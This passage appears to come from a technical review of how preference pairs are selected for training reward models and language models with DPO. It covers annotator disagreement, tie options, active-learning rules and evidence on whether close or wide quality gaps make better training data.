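The 50 to 50 split among 100 annotators could mean that every annotator is torn. It could also mean that half of them prefer the first response by 3 logits because they like short answers, and the other half prefer the second by 3 logits because they like detail. The Bradley-Terry model estimates a score difference of 0 with a standard error of 0.2 in both cases, but in the second case this precise estimate doesn't describe any annotator's preference.

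For the divided annotators, p(1 − p) also gives the wrong amount of information. The pair looks even, which implies 0.25 units per answer, but each group splits 95:5 on it, so an answer gives only 0.045 units about the score difference in that annotator's group. Uncertainty sampling would keep choosing this pair, and the new labels would mainly measure how many annotators belong to each group. The ranking would then depend on whom the developer had hired. If 60% of the pool preferred short responses, the estimated difference would settle at 0.37 logits in favour of the short response, and if 40% did, it would settle at 0.37 logits in favour of the long one.

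Asking the same people about this pair twice can distinguish torn annotators from annotators with firm but evenly split preferences. A torn annotator repeats the earlier answer 50% of the time, while one with a firm preference of 3 logits repeats it 91% of the time. Comparing different annotators can't separate the two cases, because two randomly chosen people agree half the time in both. The drift-diffusion model also predicts that the firm annotators need 40% less time to decide.

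Most disagreement is less extreme than this. Suppose annotators' own score differences for a pair vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 2 logits, and each annotator answers once. If the average shifts slightly, the overall win probability changes only about 60% as fast as it would if everyone agreed, so each answer gives about 37% as much information about the average preference. Mild disagreement therefore reduces the information in each answer, as low discernment does.

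The survey by Liu and colleagues describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and varying between annotators. Methods that adjust only for noise cannot account for all of this. The model in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that all annotators share the same weights and that nobody's discernment is below zero, so it would assign very low discernment to both groups above. A developer who knew which group each annotator belonged to could fit separate scores for each group, and their answers would no longer look like coin tosses.

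*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new type of annotator from a few examples, without retraining. It proves that choices alone are not enough to adapt to every new type. Adding response times solves the problem in the paper's drift-diffusion model, because the average choice and average response time together give a quantity proportional to the score difference. This theoretical result assumes that several annotators share exactly the same preferences and that their response times follow the model.

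### Allowing "about equal"

A simpler way to find out whether annotators are torn is to let them report a tie. In a test of AI assistants' answers, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) allowed annotators to mark two answers as equally good, and they did so in 39 of 96 comparisons (41%). A study that forced them to choose would have recorded a preference in those 39 comparisons too.

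To see how this changes the information, suppose an annotator perceives the score difference with some logistic noise and answers "about equal" if the result is within a threshold h of zero. Then

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − h)))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + h)),

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With h = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The table uses h = 0.86, which makes 41% of answers to an exactly even pair "about equal".

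| Score difference d (logits) | Forced choice | "About equal" allowed | "About equal" allowed, then discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.270 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.024 |

The extra option increases the information at every gap, because an "about equal" answer is evidence of a small difference and a definite preference is evidence of a larger one. Pairs that are further from even gain the most. A pair 2 logits apart gives 42% as much information as an even pair under forced choice, and 63% as much with the extra option. The developer therefore loses less information when the chosen pairs turn out not to be close. These figures assume that the analyst knows h, but annotators may differ in how readily they call two responses equal.

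Discarding the "about equal" answers loses most of this benefit. At a gap of 2 logits, it leaves less information than forced choice would give. The remaining answers are also more one-sided than forced choices would have been, so fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them would exaggerate small score differences, by about 41% in this example.

The "about equal" option also lets researchers distinguish torn annotators from two firmly opposed groups without asking anyone twice. Under this model, 41% of torn annotators would answer "about equal", compared with 8% of those with a firm preference of 3 logits. Among 50 annotators, that is about 20 such answers if all are torn and 4 if all have firm preferences.

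## Whether close pairs make better-trained models

A developer who buys labels wants precise scores only as a means to a better language model. The case for labelling near-even pairs therefore assumes that more information about the scores leads to a better-trained model. Recent experiments partly support this assumption for reward models, but most of the evidence on language models trained directly on comparisons is against it.

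### Four goals for the same labels

A developer might want any of four things from a set of comparisons:

- accurate scores, with small errors in the estimated score differences
- the right order in every pair
- the best response to each prompt
- a training signal that improves the language model

Fisher information measures how much comparisons help to estimate scores accurately. The other goals differ from this one and from each other, because near ties are hard to order but ordering them wrongly matters little. Suppose a reward model's estimates of score differences have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.5 logits, and the developer always picks the response with the higher estimate.

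| True score difference (logits) | Chance of taking the worse response | Average reward lost (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.085 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.0001 |

Mistakes are most common on the closest pairs, but the average loss is largest when the gap is about three quarters of a standard error, and it is small at every gap.

Counting correctly ordered pairs can favour the worse model. Suppose 50 pairs are 0.1 logits apart and 50 are 3 logits apart. Model A misorders 20 of the close pairs, and model B misorders 2 of the wide pairs. Model B gets 98% of the pairs right and model A only 80%, but model B's mistakes lose 6 logits of reward in total and model A's lose 2. If we check both models against one human label per pair, model A scores 72.9% on average and model B 72.1%, because annotators split almost evenly on the close pairs.

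A reward model can identify the best of sixteen responses without ordering all 120 pairs correctly, because only 15 of those pairs include the best one. Some researchers therefore judge a reward model by how much reward is lost when the developer uses its top choice, measured on the prompt where that loss is greatest. Zhao and Jun object that a model could pass this test while putting the second- and third-best responses in the wrong order. Their objection matters if training uses the whole range of scores, but much less if the developer generates several responses and keeps only the top one.

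### Putting every pair in order

Zhao and Jun aim for the right order in every pair. Their rule, which picks the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side, reduces to a simple formula. It selects the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the confidence interval − the size of the estimated difference.

An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An interval from 1 to 5 gives 2 − 3 = −1, and a negative value means the order is already clear. The rule is the same as uncertainty sampling when all the intervals are equally wide, and it picks the most poorly measured pair when all the estimated differences are equal.

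This explains why uncertainty sampling at first lagged on Anthropic's human labels, when most intervals were still wide and the estimated differences were uninformative. Once many pairs had a clear order, uncertainty sampling caught up while D-optimal selection stalled.

In Zhao and Jun's artificial example, where each pair depends on its own weight, the saving is still large when we include the constants. Suppose 99 pairs are 1 logit apart and one pair is 0.1 logits apart. At the usual 95% standard, each wide pair needs about 20 labels and the close pair about 1,540. A program that stops labelling each pair once its order is clear needs about 3,500 labels in total. Zhao and Jun compare their rule with one that always labels the pair with the widest interval. That rule would keep labelling all 100 pairs until it had settled the close one, using about 195,000 labels. D-optimality would label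 every pair equally often here and need about 154,000. All three rules need many labels for the close pair, but the last two use at least as many on each of the other pairs.

Even the efficient program uses 44% of its labels on a pair whose responses differ by 0.1 logits. If they differed by 0.01 logits, that pair would use 99% of the labels. Zhao and Jun have to assume that no pair is exactly tied, because no number of labels could establish an order for a tied pair. A developer who cares about reward should stop well before a near-tie takes up most of the labels.

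In the same paper, Zhao and Jun simulated a case in which uncertainty sampling fails at its own task. They used 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had score differences between 0.61 and 1 logit. The other 40 had score differences below 0.1 and nearly identical feature differences. They counted the pairs whose order was clear after 10,048 and after 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, because it concentrated on the 40 close pairs, and those labels gave little information about the features that decided the order of the rest. Differences in p(1 − p) explain almost none of this, since its value was at least 78% of the maximum for every pair.

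Their proof of correctness covers an algorithm that chooses pairs adaptively, then collects a new label for each chosen pair and uses only the new labels in the final estimate. This deals with the kind of luck that distorted adaptive comparative judgement, but it doubles the number of labels. The simulations use a simpler version that doesn't collect the second set.

Zhao and Jun's human-label tests are the closest to what a developer would do. People had labelled the comparisons in advance, and the program chose each pair without access to its label. But each pair had only one fixed label, so the program could not collect more labels for a close pair. Zhao and Jun trained only reward models and leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model that a developer trains with it.

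### Reward models and language models benefit from different pairs

In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, Melikidze and colleagues tested the rule that picks the widest confidence interval and eight other ways of choosing two of the 30 responses to each prompt. The roughly 60,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response in each pair became the preferred one. Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO.

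The table orders the methods by the average quality gap between the two responses, as rated by the language-model judge. The reward-model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, and the last column the average gain on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness.

| Method | How it picks two responses | Quality gap | Gain, reward model | Gain, fine-tuned model |
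|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | A response likely to beat all others, and its toughest rival | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DTS | The best in each of two random draws of plausible scores | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest interval for the win probability | 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 0.94 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
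| Random | Any two | 0.96 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter model's response over a 0.6-billion one's | 1.63 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible score difference | 2.59 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| DRTS | The best in one random draw of plausible scores, and the worst in another | 2.78 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| MaxMin | The highest- and lowest-scored of all 30 | 3.32 | 0.318 | 0.111 |

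For the fine-tuned models, every method with a gap above 1.6 did at least twice as well as every method with a gap below 1. AlpacaEval 2, the helpfulness benchmark, has a lot of weight in the average, and the gains were largest there. Without it, the four wide-gap methods still gained 0.05 to 0.08, and the others 0.01 to 0.04.

The quality of the reward models doesn't follow the gap in the same way. InfoMax, with a gap of 0.51, produced a much better reward model than DeltaQwen, with a gap of 1.63. DeltaQwen produced the best fine-tuned model but the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety, since it always compares the same two models. They also found that a different reward model outscored their judge on RewardBench 2 but produced significantly worse fine-tuned models when they used its scores as labels. A reward model that orders pairs well therefore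 doesn't always provide good training labels.

The two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, try to pick pairs with large gaps before anyone has labelled the responses. By contrast, MaxMin needs scores for all 30 responses before choosing two, and the UltraFeedback rule needs four scores. Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the new rules beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs from random choice, the UltraFeedback rule or the rules that look for strong responses. This result is the basis for the claim that the new rules need as little as one-sixth of the labels.

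This saving does not count the earlier preference data that the selection rules benefited from. The network that predicted the scores used a language model that its developers had already trained as a reward model. The advantage for reward models also disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds. The average reward-model gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the table's 0.278 for random pairs. The fine-tuning gains fell only slightly, to 0.114 and 0.101.

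None of the nine methods selects pairs predicted close to 50:50, so the experiment doesn't test uncertainty sampling directly. Among the methods with the smallest gaps, DTS and MaxMinLCB compare two strong responses, with average scores above 4.5 for both, while InfoMax mostly compares two weak ones. All three still did worse than random pairs for fine-tuning, so response quality alone is less likely to explain the result.

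DeltaUCB adds the estimated difference to half the width of its interval, while Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the difference from that half-width.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Half the interval's width | Zhao and Jun's value | DeltaUCB's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and well measured | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Clear but poorly measured | 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

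Both rules give the unfamiliar pair a high value and the close, well-measured pair a low one. They differ on the clear pair. More labels aren't needed to order it, but it may still be excellent training material.

### Learning from two weak responses

DeltaUCB and DRTS are based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a language model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what the model already produces.

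A simple test measured how training changed the number of bold section headings a small Llama model wrote. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

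DPO evidently learned the direction of the preference but not the intended amount. The data contain no upsets to limit the estimated preference, as with a record of twenty wins and no losses, so training keeps pushing the model in the same direction until something else stops it.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The original recipe uses responses from much larger models, and scoring them with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred, without using a judge. The starting model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. Training on the original preference data raised the average to 63.0, and training on the replacement data raised it to 63.4. GPT-4o judged the larger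 model's response better in 80.5% of the replacement pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for those same pairs gave an average of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues then varied the gap by using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models of different sizes. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average scores. Performance improved with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Pairing the largest model with either of the next two sizes left the trained model worse than before training. DPO had made both responses in these pairs less likely. They suspect that lowering both likelihoods does the most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

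The threshold of 0.55 doesn't hold in ActiveUltraFeedback, where random pairs had an average gap of 0.96 and still did much worse than pairs with wider gaps. But the two figures measure different things. Geng and colleagues subtracted one model's average score from another's, so pairs in which the smaller model did better reduced the gap. In ActiveUltraFeedback the judge always labelled the higher-scored response as preferred, so every pair increased the average, even when the scores differed only because of the judge's errors.

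Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. The update moves the student's weights towards the better teacher's and away from the weaker one's, so errors that the teachers share cancel. The useful part of the update is proportional to

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²),

where a₁, a₂ and a₀ measure how closely the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student match the correct weights, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a₀ = 0.8, a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4. The student then answers correctly 80% of the time and its teachers 70% and 63% of the time, but the useful part is still positive, at 0.072. If the weaker teacher improves to a₂ = 0.55, which is 69% correct, the useful part falls to 0.018.

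The student improves only if the useful part outweighs whatever the teachers' remaining errors add to the student's own. In a model with many weights, unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction, so most pairs of teachers meet this condition. Errors shared by a family of language models may align more often than the random errors in the theorem.

### Why a clear preference helps DPO

The advantage of large gaps is visible in the first step of DPO training. The slope of the log-likelihood is y − p, as before, but p is now the win probability according to the language model. Before training, the model is identical to its starting version, so all its implicit rewards are zero and p is one half for every pair. Each label therefore pushes the model by the same amount, 0.5, towards the winning response.

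If annotators prefer the better response with probability P, the average push towards it is P − 1/2, with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)).

| True win probability P | Average push towards the better response | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 2.06 |

On a 55:45 pair, almost half of the labels push the model toward the less preferred response. One label on a 90:10 pair indicates the preferred response far more reliably, even though it contains less information about the size of the gap. Fisher information describes how precisely many labels determine a score difference once the estimate is close to the truth, but fine-tuning starts with no estimate and usually uses each pair only once or a few times.

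*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) proposes this mechanism in general terms, saying that the training update has a high signal-to-noise ratio if the preferred response is substantially better. The paper also recommends removing pairs where a reward model scores the rejected response higher, since those labels are probably wrong.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that DPO does poorly on pairs with small differences in reward. But with 200 responses per prompt, training worked best when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average, rather than when it was the lowest-scoring one and the difference was largest. A Llama model trained on such pairs had a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points higher than with the usual way of constructing pairs. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may have an obvious flaw that the model would almost never produce, so learning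 to avoid it would help little.

A large gap also doesn't help if both responses are poor in an important respect. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO can't directly make excellent responses more likely if the comparisons never include any, and recommends covering high-reward responses as well as choosing clear preferences. But in Geng and colleagues' experiments, improving the preferred responses further helped little once they were about as good as the model's own. The model still has to extrapolate beyond what it has seen, though, and the bold headings show how badly that can go.

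The case for close contrasts is strongest when the aim is to suppress bad responses that resemble good ones. A model that has learned to avoid obviously harmful responses, which are easy contrasts, may still produce subtly harmful ones. *HPS* (2025) trains the model to favor the preferred response over the rejected responses with the highest rewards. If the preferred response outscores the closest rejected response by a safe margin, it also outscores all the others.

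Which gap works best can also depend on the training method. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a version of DPO whose training loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates by more than a set margin. Data with small gaps and reliable rankings needed a milder margin than data with large gaps. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two alternatives, IPO and SimPO. Given a lot of data, random pairs and DTS then came much closer to the wide-gap methods. Part of the advantage of large gaps is therefore specific to DPO.

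### Large for the judge, small for the model

Studies of DPO use the word "margin" for two different gaps between a pair of responses. One is the difference between their scores from a separate reward model. The other is the difference between their implicit rewards, β log(q/q₀), under the language model being trained. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), an early application of active learning to DPO, used the implicit margin, which is convenient because DPO has no separate reward model.

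By 2025 the advice had become contradictory. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, cite earlier work that improved training by keeping pairs with large reward-model gaps, and other work that improved it by keeping pairs with small implicit gaps. The two rules often disagree about the same pair. They suggest ranking pairs by

size of the reward-model gap − size of the implicit gap.

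A pair scores highly if its reward-model gap is large and the language model's implicit gap is small. If both gaps are 3, the score is zero, because the language model has already learned the preference. The DPO slope is also small when the language model already favours the preferred response by 3 logits. For a label that agrees, it is only 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. If both gaps are close to zero, the score is also close to zero, because the pair is nearly a tie and there is little to learn. Before DPO training starts, all the implicit gaps are zero, so the rule selects the pairs with the largest reward-model gaps.

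Huang and colleagues ignore the signs of the two gaps to avoid bad labels. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Keeping the signs would give this pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, because the models disagree. Their rule subtracts the sizes of the gaps instead, which gives 0.7, below that rule's average of 1.3. When they asked GPT-4 to check the top tenth of pairs, it agreed with the reward model's labels much more often for pairs chosen by their rule than for pairs chosen by the signed version. But their rule also passes over pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong, and those would be the most valuable to correct.

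They tested the rule by training Llama and Gemma models on the 40% of pairs that each method ranked highest. The rule beat both random selection and selection by either gap alone. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also uses the implicit gap, as a measure of how difficult a pair is for the model. It reports better results than margin-based selection for both reward models and DPO.

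By contrast, a theoretical result in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) favours pairs with a large gap in both the reward and the language model's own probabilities, provided that the two agree, because DPO should then converge faster. However, the argument compares upper limits on the remaining error, and a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. The model may also learn little from converging quickly on pairs it already ranks correctly.

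Huang and colleagues' rule agrees better with the near-even principle than its preference for large gaps suggests. It selects pairs that the language model rates as nearly even but whose scores are far apart. Expected information gain also favours these unfamiliar pairs, and both approaches avoid known ties. Uncertainty sampling goes wrong for both fine-tuning and measurement because it doesn't distinguish unfamiliar pairs from known ties. The rule's agreement with the principle is incomplete, because a pair whose large gap is already known has little information value but can still give DPO a reliable training signal.

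### Who gave the labels

The rule can only subtract one gap from the other after a reward model has scored both responses. It therefore reduces the amount of training and not the number of labels. The main experiments differ in this respect and in the source of their labels:

| Study | Source of the labels | When the pairs were selected | Pairs that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | People | Before the program saw the labels | Those whose order was least clear, for reward models |
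| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Before labelling, except for MaxMin and UltraFeedback | Those with large quality gaps, for DPO |
| Geng and colleagues | The sizes of the two models | Before training, with no labelling | Those with at least a moderate gap, for DPO |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | A reward model | After scoring | Those with a large but not extreme gap, for DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | A reward model | After scoring | Those with a large gap for the reward model and a small one for the language model |

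The source of the labels matters because p(1 − p) assumes that answers vary at random. When people split 60:40 on a pair, the size of the minority shows how close the scores are. A reward model gives the same answer every time, so its labels on a close pair don't show this, but a developer can read the gap directly from the model's two scores.

The choice of reward model also matters most for close pairs. *Less is More* (2025) shows that the pair with the largest gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about equally well on a standard benchmark. It also finds only a weak correlation between reward-model gaps and implicit gaps, and proposes combining several sources before selecting pairs. If two reward models can disagree about a pair that is clear under one of them, their labels on close pairs will often reflect each model's own biases, and querying the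 same model again will not average those out.

Human labels have the opposite weakness, since single answers on close pairs are noisy but many together are informative. The experiments in which DPO did better with large gaps all used labels from machines or based on model sizes, and the experiment with human labels covered only reward models. None of the five had people label near-even and lopsided pairs from the same pool and then compared the language models trained on each set.
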